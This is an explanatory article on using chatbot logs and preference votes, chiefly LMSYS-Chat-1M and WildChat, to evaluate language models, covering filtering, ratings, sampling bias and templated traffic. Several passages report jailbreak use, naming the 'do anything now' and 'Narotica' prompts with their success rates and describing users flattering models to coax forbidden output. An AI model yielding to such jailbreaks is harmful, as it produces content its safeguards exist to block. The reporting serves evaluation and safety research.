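# Chat logs and human preference data as sources for evaluating language models

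## Chat logs, preference labels and what makes a source reliable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers and researchers evaluate these models by giving them a set of prompts and grading the answers. When a question has one right answer, as in a mathematics test, they can grade with an answer key. Most requests to a chatbot, such as a request for a cover letter, have no answer key, so evaluators have turned to chat logs and preference labels. A chat log is a stored record of conversations between users and a language model, with whatever metadata the collector kept, such as time, language or country. A preference label is a person's recorded judgement of which of two or more model answers is better.

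Fresh questions from users also help avoid a problem with fixed test questions, which tend to leak into the data on which developers train later models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for building a public website where visitors ask their own questions and vote on the answers.

But nobody drew the people in these records at random. They found a website, accepted a consent form, took a paid job or happened to be a company's customers, and a result that holds for them may fail for everyone else. The data arrive by seven main routes:

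- A research group opens a demonstration site where visitors can try models, and stores what they type, as with LMSYS-Chat-1M.
- Researchers offer a commercial model free of charge to anyone who consents to publication of the chats; Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered about a million conversations this way.
- Users choose to share single conversations, and someone collects them, as with ShareGPT.
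- Companies log their production traffic, the conversations a deployed model has with its actual users, and seldom release it.
- Volunteers vote between two answers on a site such as Chatbot Arena.
- Companies and laboratories pay annotators to compare answers under written instructions.
- Researchers recruit a panel from chosen countries or groups and record who its members are.

### From a conversation to a score

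Turning chat logs into a published score takes more steps than most leaderboards show. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe all the steps for the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They began with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and everything not in English, then used software to sort the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, scored each prompt's quality, giving one point for each of seven traits, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts scoring below 6 and whole topics averaging below 5. From the 500 or so remaining topics, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts.

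Each model under test writes a new answer to each prompt, so the answers in the log are no longer needed. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person, rates each new answer against a fixed baseline model's answer on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. This produces 1,000 judgements per model for about $20, and a statistical model turns them into a ranking.

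Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from WildChat in a similar way, but made different choices. They discarded very short and very long queries, toxic conversations, non-English ones and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and those that all three found easy were removed before human review. The final set has 1,024 tasks. The judge uses a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task, such as whether an essay runs to the 1,200 words the user asked for. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, also uses yes-or-no criteria, but several judges filter out poor criteria before scoring.

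Every filter changes what the score measures. In an extreme case, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) searched the opening messages of 3.2 million WildChat conversations for English small talk that led chatbots to break certain design rules. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the failure rate on it does not measure how often an ordinary user meets such a failure, because the builders chose messages that produced failures.

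What users type depends on what the system has just told them, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, an argument for treating AI evaluation as social-science measurement. This creates a problem in longer conversations that filtering cannot remove. WildBench includes up to four earlier turns as context, and an older model wrote the chatbot's side of those turns. A user who wrote "shorter, please" was reacting to one particular long reply. If the same message goes to a model that would have been brief, the exchange makes little sense.

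In a Chatbot Arena "battle", a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues drop conversations in which a model or company name came up, because those votes were no longer blind. The person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers, so the chat logs and the preference labels come from the same self-selected group.

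### Whose prompts, and in what proportions

A score is meaningful only in relation to a target population, which is the set of users and uses the evaluation is meant to cover. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define this population before they collect data, and to decide, for instance, whether it covers typical use or deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the target population and the people or conversations in a dataset. Users' motives alone can cause it. Visitors came to the LMSYS site to test models, whereas WildChat's users came to get daily tasks done, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025). The paper found that the LMSYS conversations were shorter and contained more odd or ill-defined requests than WildChat's.

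Much of a source's unreliability comes from its prompt distribution, the mix of tasks, topics, languages and lengths among its prompts. If model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts but only 45% of everyday prompts, A's overall win rate depends on the share of each kind in the source, even when neither model changes.

| Coding share of the log | Calculation | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
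| 70% | 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 45% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 45% | 48.0% |

A leads in one log and trails in the other. The lead changes hands where coding makes up exactly a third of the prompts.

Real sources differ by more than this. Lin and colleagues counted over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto as coding and debugging, while Zhao and colleagues classed 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding. The two teams used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, and Arena-Hard-Auto's quality filter favours technical problems by design. Still, if everything else counted as everyday use, the imaginary model A would score 53.6% on Arena-Hard-Auto's mix and 46.0% on WildChat's. Neither mix is wrong in itself, and a firm that sells a programming assistant may be better served by Arena-Hard-Auto's.

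Sometimes the mix of requests in a log does not reflect its users as a whole, because one person's project can fill a large part of it with templated prompts, which are near-identical requests sent in bulk, usually by a script. Metadata are of limited help in spotting this, because many logs identify users only by a hashed IP (a scrambled internet address), which does not always correspond to one person. A whole office may share one address, and Zhao and colleagues saw some users' addresses change in the middle of a conversation.

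The mix of prompts also varies within a single log. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) split WildChat's English prompts by date, place and type of user, and measured the overlap with MAUVE, a similarity score on which values near zero mean little overlap. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged only 0.05. They also trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. When the groups differed in how early they had joined and how heavily they used the service, these models lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on the second group's own prompts. The experiment concerns training data and used GPT-4o as the judge, so it does not show that leaderboard rankings would change to the same degree. Still, the results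 make it hard to treat "user prompts" as one stable category.

### From votes to ratings

With dozens of models and few votes for any given pair, evaluators need a way to place all of them on one scale. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise votes into one score per model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then on the customary scale:

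P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

A model has a 50% chance of beating one with an equal rating. A 100-point lead raises that to about 64%, a 200-point lead to about 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the starting point is arbitrary. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) centres its ratings on 1,000. A computer fits the ratings by finding the set that makes the observed votes most probable. The scale comes from Elo, the chess rating system, which Chatbot Arena used at first. Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry scores because they are better suited to statistical estimation.

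Inverting the formula converts the win rates in the coding example to leaderboard points. A win rate of 55.5% corresponds to a 38-point lead and 48% to a 14-point deficit, so changing only the chat log moves model A by 52 points relative to B.

Among the assumptions behind the fit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists unbiased sampling of comparisons and a chain of battles connecting every model to every other. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of selection. They know those chances because they set them. No one knows the chance that a given kind of person visits the site and votes, so no similar correction exists for the voters.

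Another assumption is that one number per model is enough. Moondra and colleagues found that ratings fitted to votes in one language or language family often disagree with the global ranking. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the predicted odds on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings imply. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The order is therefore more reliable than the odds, which are least reliable for comparing a new version of a model with the old one, the comparison for which laboratories most want them.

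### Provenance, reliability and representativeness

People who call a dataset "good" may mean any of three things, and a source can have one without the others.

Provenance is the documented history of a dataset: who collected it, from whom, how, when, on what terms, and what has changed since. A carefully documented chat log can still come from an unusual group of users. Without documentation, though, outsiders can't check whether a log matches the target population, even if it matches perfectly.

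Reliability is the extent to which a result would recur with a new sample, different annotators or a repeated measurement. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish it from validity using two questions from political science, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Their example of poor reliability is a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The model was probably not measuring his teaching. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same distinction to LLM judges, where it matters because a judge that consistently favors long answers can give repeatable but wrong results.

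The reliability of human preference labels depends heavily on the annotator pool, the group from which the labelers are drawn. Chiang and colleagues compiled figures showing that these pools vary widely in size. One widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of about 2,400 each. Chatbot Arena at the time had 243,329 conversations from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Replacing a few people in the Anthropic pool could therefore shift the result.

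To check whether two annotators would give the same labels, researchers often compute Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers, agree on 80, and each pick model A's answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each picks model A 85 times in 100, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.22. Two members of Liu and colleagues' team, both trained and using shared guidelines, labelled the same 54 or so conversations for signs of user feedback. Their kappa was 0.70 for a yes-or-no label and 0.60 for six finer categories. On questions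 of preference, a low kappa may mean carelessness or honest differences of taste, and kappa alone is not enough to tell which.

Representativeness is the hardest of the three to define. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace meanings from "typical" through "proportionate" to "covering everyone". WildChat has a kind of coverage, with 68 languages, but we can't infer that Russian speakers write 12% of the world's chatbot messages from the fact that they wrote 12% of WildChat's. No sample can match its population on every trait at once, so a claim that a log is representative has to specify the population and the respect in which the log represents it. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the method of drawing a sample rather than to the sample itself, and modern survey sampling requires that each unit have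 a known chance of inclusion, which is not the case for public chat logs.

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. Its methods were documented and its margins of error were tiny. By May 2021 it overstated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points, and at one point it was less informative than a random sample of ten people. A panel of about 1,000, recruited by post from a list of home addresses, was much more accurate. The error in a sample average is the product of three terms: the correlation between a person's answer and their being in the sample, the square root of (N − n)/n for a sample of n from a population of N, and the standard deviation of answers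 in the population. If the population is a thousand times the size of the sample and evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a correlation of just 0.01 produces an error of about 16 points. Few people would notice a bias that small in a chat log, and nobody could measure it without outside knowledge of the whole population.

Conversely, a sample can represent its log faithfully and still be a poor test of models. Li and colleagues compared 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat with 250 that their quality filter had selected from the same source. The random set separated 75.6% of model pairs with confidence, against 86.7% for the filtered set, because easy prompts ("hi" is a real example) give models little chance to differ. Its rank correlation with human preferences was 45.5%, against 91.5%. The measure of human preferences was Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from other people with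 other requests, so some of the gap in correlation may reflect a real difference between the two sets of users. Drawing more prompts from WildChat would not remove that part of the gap.

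## LMSYS-Chat-1M: conversations from a research demonstration site

In 2023 LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, ran a free website where anyone could chat with Vicuna, a model the group had trained, and other models. AI companies kept their far larger logs private, so the group gathered its own. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset of one million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 internet addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors were not paid and did not have to register, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release what they typed. The group also published regular leaderboards to keep people interested, which probably drew visitors who cared about how models rank.

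The site had three interfaces. Visitors could chat with a single model, enter a battle between two unnamed models picked at random, or choose two models to compare side by side. The release mixes all three, though later papers often describe it more narrowly. Liu and colleagues write as if every visitor had compared two anonymous models. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) traces all the conversations to the Chatbot Arena interface, while Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, refers to a "direct-chat subset". Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) point out in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that outsiders cannot separate the interfaces, because the records don't show which one was used. Much of the log probably comes from single-model chats, since almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and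 random draws from a list of 25 would hardly give one model that share.

Each record holds an ID, the name of one model, the text, the detected language, and scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks messages for sexual content, harassment, violence and similar problems. LMSYS tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones for safety research. According to LMSYS's dataset card, software also replaced people's names with markers such as NAME_1, with occasional mistakes. Kireyev prints an example in which the software replaced "DAN" as if it were a person's name. The text is a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety rules) that tells the model to play "DAN", short for "do anything now".

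The licence bars users from passing the data on, and LMSYS can require them to delete it at any time. These terms make work based on the log harder to check. For example, Zeng and colleagues published their code and summary tables but share their labelled messages only with other licence holders.

### What the million conversations contain

Zheng and colleagues give counts for seven of the models, from which the percentages below follow.

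| Model | Conversations | Share of the release | Conversations with a flagged user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 49.1% | 3.2% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 3.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

The two Vicuna models in the table account for 52% of the release. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) puts Vicuna's share at about 70% but gives no count. For that to be right, the smaller Vicuna-7B would need about 178,000 conversations, nearly three times as many as Alpaca-13B. Zheng and colleagues argue that the dominance of one model matters little, since researchers can keep the prompts and generate new answers with any model. That works for opening prompts but less well for follow-ups to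 Vicuna's answers.

Zeng and colleagues found that 78% of the conversations are in English, followed by Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Language-detection software identified 154 languages in all.

Zheng and colleagues mapped the topics by sampling 100,000 English conversations, dropping messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, and using software to sort the rest into 20 clusters by meaning. GPT-4 then summarised each cluster from its 100 most central messages. They report that most questions concern coding and software, which fill five of the clusters. Three others hold unsafe requests. Two contain many templated prompts, and Zheng and colleagues caution that the map might not match real-world topics. The clusters also overlap, and *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* had to merge several before using them.

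The moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 62% had sexual content and 39% harassment, with some overlap. The true share of unsafe conversations is probably higher. On a small test set built around harmful messages that one version of the tool had missed, a later version scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, while GPT-4 scored 0.71.

The table also shows that visitors flagged for unsafe messages were concentrated among users of particular models, with the rate for Vicuna-33B seven times that for Vicuna-13B. Zeng and colleagues asked whether some models provoke abuse or attract it. They looked at opening messages, which visitors write before the model has answered. The share of these that the tool flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models. For messages written after an answer, it ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the difference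 between models therefore comes from who chose them and what they came to write. Comparing two models by their logged conversations also means comparing two sets of visitors, a problem that giving every model the same prompts avoids.

### What the records leave out

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the log's weaknesses. They write that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, so findings may not apply to other groups of people. The release has no preference labels because the team wanted to examine the quality of the votes first. They also kept repeated and low-quality prompts to show the traffic as it was.

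Going by Zeng and colleagues' figures, more than a third of the English opening messages duplicate another one, and the 6,403 messages that matched their jailbreak patterns contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Some duplicates may be battles stored once per model, since each record names only one model. Removing repeats reduced the gap in harassment in opening messages between the most and least affected models from 36-fold to 15-fold.

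Later researchers found other gaps in the dataset. Kireyev studied whether people stop chatting after a model refuses a request. Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt is sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In one pair of conversations, Vicuna-13B received the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The conversation ended when it refused, and the visitor wrote again when it complied. Comparing many such cases gives an estimate of a refusal's effect, provided nothing else differs between the conversations. Kireyev could test that condition more fully in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which lacks three kinds of metadata.

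In WildChat, the refusal rate of a single version of GPT-4-Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024, but adjusting for date changed Kireyev's estimates by at most 0.13 percentage points. Researchers can't repeat this check on LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no timestamps. Llama 2 came out only in July 2023, so comparisons between its visitors and Vicuna's partly reflect differences between late summer and spring, to an unknown degree.

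LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so researchers can group near-identical prompts but cannot link one person's different requests. They also cannot limit how much each person contributes, as the makers of WildBench did. LMSYS counted users' IP addresses but did not release them, even in hashed form. Without identifiers, repeated conversations from the same people can make a result look more certain than it is. One of Kireyev's WildChat samples had 29,936 risky conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, many from the same people. When these were treated as independent, refusals seemed to make users significantly more likely to continue. Grouping the conversations by hashed IP address made the standard error 6.55 times as large, which is like cutting the sample to about 700 independent conversations. The estimate was still a rise of 8.2 points, but its 95% interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2, which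 includes zero.

**Sampling settings.** Visitors could use sliders to change temperature and top-p, two settings that control how random a model's word choice is. The log does not record the values they chose. When one visitor got a refusal and another got an answer, the cause may have been chance or different settings. People who change the settings may also be more likely to keep trying. WildChat records these settings, and in the samples Kireyev used, at least 99.6% of conversations used the defaults.

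### Testing a model and using one

Someone who asks a riddle to test a model may leave once it fails, having learned what they wanted to know, while someone who needs a cover letter has to come back and get it fixed. Liu and colleagues looked for this difference by hand-labelling follow-up messages that reacted to the previous answer, for example by correcting it, rephrasing the request or praising the answer. The user's second message was such a reaction in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations (58%) and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations (88%). The samples are small, but the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked them because they contained feedback somewhere, which should have narrowed the gap.

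Praise also means different things in the two logs. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on the seven traits that Li's team used for Arena-Hard-Auto, and WildChat's prompts scored higher overall. Within WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored highest, perhaps because users were thanking the model for a good answer to a clear and demanding request. In LMSYS they scored lowest, and many were jailbreak attempts in which the visitor praised the model to coax it further. A developer who counted all praise in the LMSYS log as a sign of success would reward some of the model's worst behaviour.

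The timing of abuse also suggests that visitors were testing the models. In the LMSYS log, the moderation tool flagged 1.44% of opening messages for harassment or hate, but only 0.50% of second messages. Zeng and colleagues found a similar drop in jailbreaks and demands. They conclude that visitors arrived with prepared attacks, though bulk submissions would produce much the same pattern. They also warn against treating any of their rates as typical of everyday chatbot use.

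A log full of testers is an advantage for some purposes, such as comparing how well models resist known attacks. Zheng and colleagues took the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models and replayed these 50 conversations to several models. The moderation tool flagged 16% of Llama-2-13B-chat's answers, 34% of GPT-4's and 74% of Alpaca-13B's. These rates don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer. Kireyev describes the users of both the LMSYS and WildChat sites as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers, so WildChat is not a pure record of everyday use either.

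### Choosing the Arena-Hard prompts

The first Arena-Hard benchmark, Arena-Hard-200, came from this log. Zheng and colleagues started with the Chatbot Arena conversations, which outsiders cannot identify in the log. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo score each prompt from 1 to 10 for its potential to test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. To check the scores, they looked at visitors' votes on 50 prompts scored above 8 and 50 scored below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the top set and 22% of the bottom set. They then kept the 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-4 all scored at least 9, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

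With 50 prompts in each set, those win rates have margins of error of more than ten points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. The win rate therefore depends strongly on which prompts are selected. In a log with one top-rated prompt for every nine bottom-rated ones, GPT-4 would win about 25% of the time, less than half its rate on the top-rated prompts.

Arena-Hard-Auto followed in 2024 and draws on a separate pool of Chatbot Arena prompts. Li and colleagues replaced the single score with the seven-trait checklist and added the sorting by topic. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. To test the checklist, they compared GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of 200 prompts with the majority rating of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that the models rate test prompts by broadly similar standards,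 but it doesn't show that users would agree with the ratings.

Arena-Hard-Auto keeps one prompt in 400 from the pool. Because Li and colleagues took two prompts from every topic they drew, a topic with 500 prompts has the same weight as one with 20. An evaluator who knew the original sizes could correct this by giving larger topics more weight, but could not correct for topics that the filter removed entirely, since the benchmark has no prompts from them. The benchmark's ranking of 20 models correlated 93.2% with Chatbot Arena's English ranking and 96.7% with the version based only on hard prompts. The benchmark is best used to predict how models compare on difficult, mostly technical requests.

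The selection process now matters more than the original 200 prompts, because Li and colleagues turned it into software called BenchBuilder, which can build a new test from any large log. Rating 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo, or $45 with an open model, so developers can afford to replace a test once it becomes too easy for models. The team also used BenchBuilder to select their set of WildChat prompts, Wild-Hard-Auto.

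Newer logs have also filled some of the gaps in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Chatbot Arena continued to collect prompts together with votes. Zhong and colleagues report that WildChat had grown to 3.2 million conversations by July 2025, with timestamps and hashed IPs. Researchers still use LMSYS-Chat-1M to see how people treat many different models on one site, which is not possible with a log of a single company's models. In late 2026, when its newest models were more than three years old, Zeng and colleagues used it for this purpose, as did Kireyev.

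## WildChat: free chatbot access in exchange for published conversations

People who wanted help writing a cover letter had little reason to visit the LMSYS site. WildChat attracted some of them by offering free access to GPT-4, for which OpenAI normally charged. In April 2023, researchers from three universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. The researchers paid for the usage, and Zhao and colleagues report that they suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of budget.

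Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to the use of their data. The first screen listed what the researchers would collect and warned that they might publish it, share it with third parties and keep it for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked them to confirm that "my data may be published or shared". Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, wonder how many people read the agreement or understood what it implied. If someone later regrets a conversation, deleting it from the official release does not delete the copies that other researchers have already downloaded.

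Each record holds the text, the time, the model, the visitor's country and state (estimated from the IP address), a hashed IP, and the browser's version and preferred languages. Researchers can often use these details to link several conversations to one person. The service had stored 2.7 million separate exchanges, which the team joined into conversations using the same details.

Before release, software searched the text for names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links and removed what it found, but it missed some. Gupta and colleagues report that other researchers later found personal and sensitive details in the published text and alerted WildChat's makers, who took steps to remove them. Copies of WildChat downloaded at different times may therefore differ, so a study should give the date of its copy.

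Zhao and colleagues counted 204,736 IP addresses in the first release. About 22% of the data came from the United States, 16% from Russia, 10% from China and 5% from Hong Kong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the free service may have attracted people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, people with less money, and people who wanted to push the model towards forbidden content. About 53% of the exchanges are in English, compared with 78% in the LMSYS log. The average message is much longer, at 296 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 70. A minority of very long messages greatly raises that average, as the standard deviation of over 1,600 tokens indicates.

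### Two releases, each in two versions

The first release covers April 2023 to April 2024, and the second continues to July 2025. Each has a full version and a smaller one that leaves out conversations that either OpenAI's moderation tool or the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for the smaller versions. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) uses the full version of the second release.

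| Release | Full version | Without flagged conversations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 | 837,989 | 19% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4,743,336 | 3,199,860 | 33% |

The dataset most people download as "WildChat-4.8M" has 3.2 million conversations, after 1.54 million were removed. Suh and colleagues found that about 759,000 of its conversations also appear in the first release, so results from the two datasets do not independently confirm each other.

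Removing flagged conversations also changes the mix of topics. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-o4-mini to sort the 573,453 English conversations in the full first release, and found that 34% contained a request for fiction, a broad category that includes role-play and erotica. The toxicity tools had flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and, based on the same counts, 7% of the rest. Dropping the flagged conversations lowers fiction's share from 34% to about 27%, and a researcher comparing results from the two versions may mistake this for a change in what people ask.

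Even after the removal, Deshmukh and colleagues found many erotic and otherwise explicit prompts in the part labelled non-toxic. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.5% of the user messages in the first release, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

### Templated prompts

Several teams that wanted to train models on WildChat first looked for repeated text and found a great deal of it. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, counted seven-word phrases in the opening messages of 478,498 English conversations and read the most frequent ones. They traced one template to as many as 81,196 conversations, about 17% of the total. Removing all near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

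Suh and colleagues applied a stricter rule, dropping any conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word phrase that occurred more than 100 times in the whole collection. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a narrower definition in their audit, calling a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters.

| Audit | Conversations examined | Share repeated |
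|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | 478,498 English, first release | 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 474,405 English, first release | 36% |
| Suh and colleagues | 1,016,665 English, second release only | 76% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | about 3.2 million, all languages, second release | 39% |

Suh and colleagues' filter cut the second release from 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. Some of the removed conversations may have been written by people rather than scripts, since many people type common seven-word phrases such as "I want you to act as a". A fixed limit of 100 occurrences also catches more ordinary phrases as a collection grows, because an equally common phrase appears twice as often in twice as much text. This explains part of the increase from 36% to 76% in the share of conversations removed.

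Much of the jump is real, however. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, and the ten most common account for over 15% of the second release. The largest, with 200,698 conversations, has the model play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others have it decide whether a text is a job advertisement, translate recipes into French, or write film descriptions in Russian. These templates appear to come from other people's software that used the free chatbot as a back end.

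Nine of the ten templates surge after September 2024. The exception is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and it may be the one that Naous and colleagues saw, since their data end earlier. The number of internet addresses jumped in the same period, while the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. Limiting each address to one conversation would therefore do little to remove this traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed only conversations from before September 2024. Removing the templates shrank the spikes by more than half but still left an abnormal number of conversations and addresses.

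Repeated prompts can also come from a person typing them. Gupta and colleagues describe one user who sent more than 30 versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to prevent her parents' marriage. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar story prompts and worked out which earlier prompt each one revised. In 94% of cases the earlier prompt was in a different conversation, because people had opened a new chat to try again. A filter that deletes near-copies will delete some of these revisions along with prompts sent by scripts, so the filtered data will probably understate how often people revise their prompts.

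### A few hundred storytellers

The heaviest users have a large effect on WildChat's mix of topics. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. They put the number of fiction users at roughly 10,000. On these figures, about 200 people, averaging some 770 conversations each, wrote 27% of all the English conversations in the first release.

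When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the total fell from 34% to 7.1%. The first figure describes the work the chatbots did, while the second is closer to what a typical user wanted. An evaluator who draws prompts at random from WildChat will therefore overrepresent a small group of users who, as Gupta and colleagues show, like familiar plots and many variations on them.

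These estimates depend on guesses about which addresses belong to the same person. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state when they had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 presumed users. This method can link the addresses of someone who writes both at home and in a library. It also merges strangers who pasted the same template, as the team acknowledges, so a few apparent heavy users may be several people. Deshmukh and colleagues had the same problem with the second release, where near-identical stories often came from different addresses. They suspected that one person was switching networks, but could not rule out that several people had copied a prompt from a forum.

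Small groups also produced many of the attempts to bypass the model's rules. Zhao and colleagues found a jailbreak called "Narotica", which asks for sexual stories, 3,903 times from 211 addresses. The better-known "do anything now" prompt appeared 2,337 times from 531 addresses. As measured by the toxicity tools, Narotica succeeded 62% of the time and "do anything now" 16%. A safety test built from a random sample of WildChat's jailbreaks would therefore draw heavily on prompts from the Narotica group.

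### How WildChat differs from Bing Copilot

WildChat has nonetheless been used to describe chatbot users in general. The Washington Post used a random sample of 458 queries from it to report what people ask chatbots. According to Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, the Post classed 21% as creative writing and role-play, 18% as homework help, 17% as search and other inquiries, 15% as work or business, and 7% as coding. The 21% has a margin of error of about four points, which accounts for sampling from WildChat but not for any difference between WildChat and other people's chats. On the project's website, the Allen Institute for AI warns that the chatbots mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, who may not represent the broader population.

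Hicke and Tomlinson could test this because they had access to conversations from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. (Tomlinson works at Microsoft Research, and Hicke was an intern there.) They studied conversations in the English-language interface from April to September 2024, and excluded anyone who had used Copilot between January and March so that most of the remaining users would be new.

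Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained hardly any frequent users. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore stratified their sample by the number of days each person used Copilot. They drew about 250 people for each number of days from 1 to 49, and about 250 who had used it on 50 days or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They classed users with 1 to 10 active days as low-activity, 11 to 25 as middle, and 26 or more as high. To follow trends across the whole service, they also drew about 1,000 conversations from each day.

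For WildChat, the researchers treated each hashed IP address as a user. They excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations, because these were probably shared networks. They then used GPT-4o-mini to classify the conversations from both services by intent, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and by topic, which the paper calls the domain.

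To compare two mixes, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each mix lies from the average of the two. If category i has share p in one mix and q in the other, and m is the average of p and q, then:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

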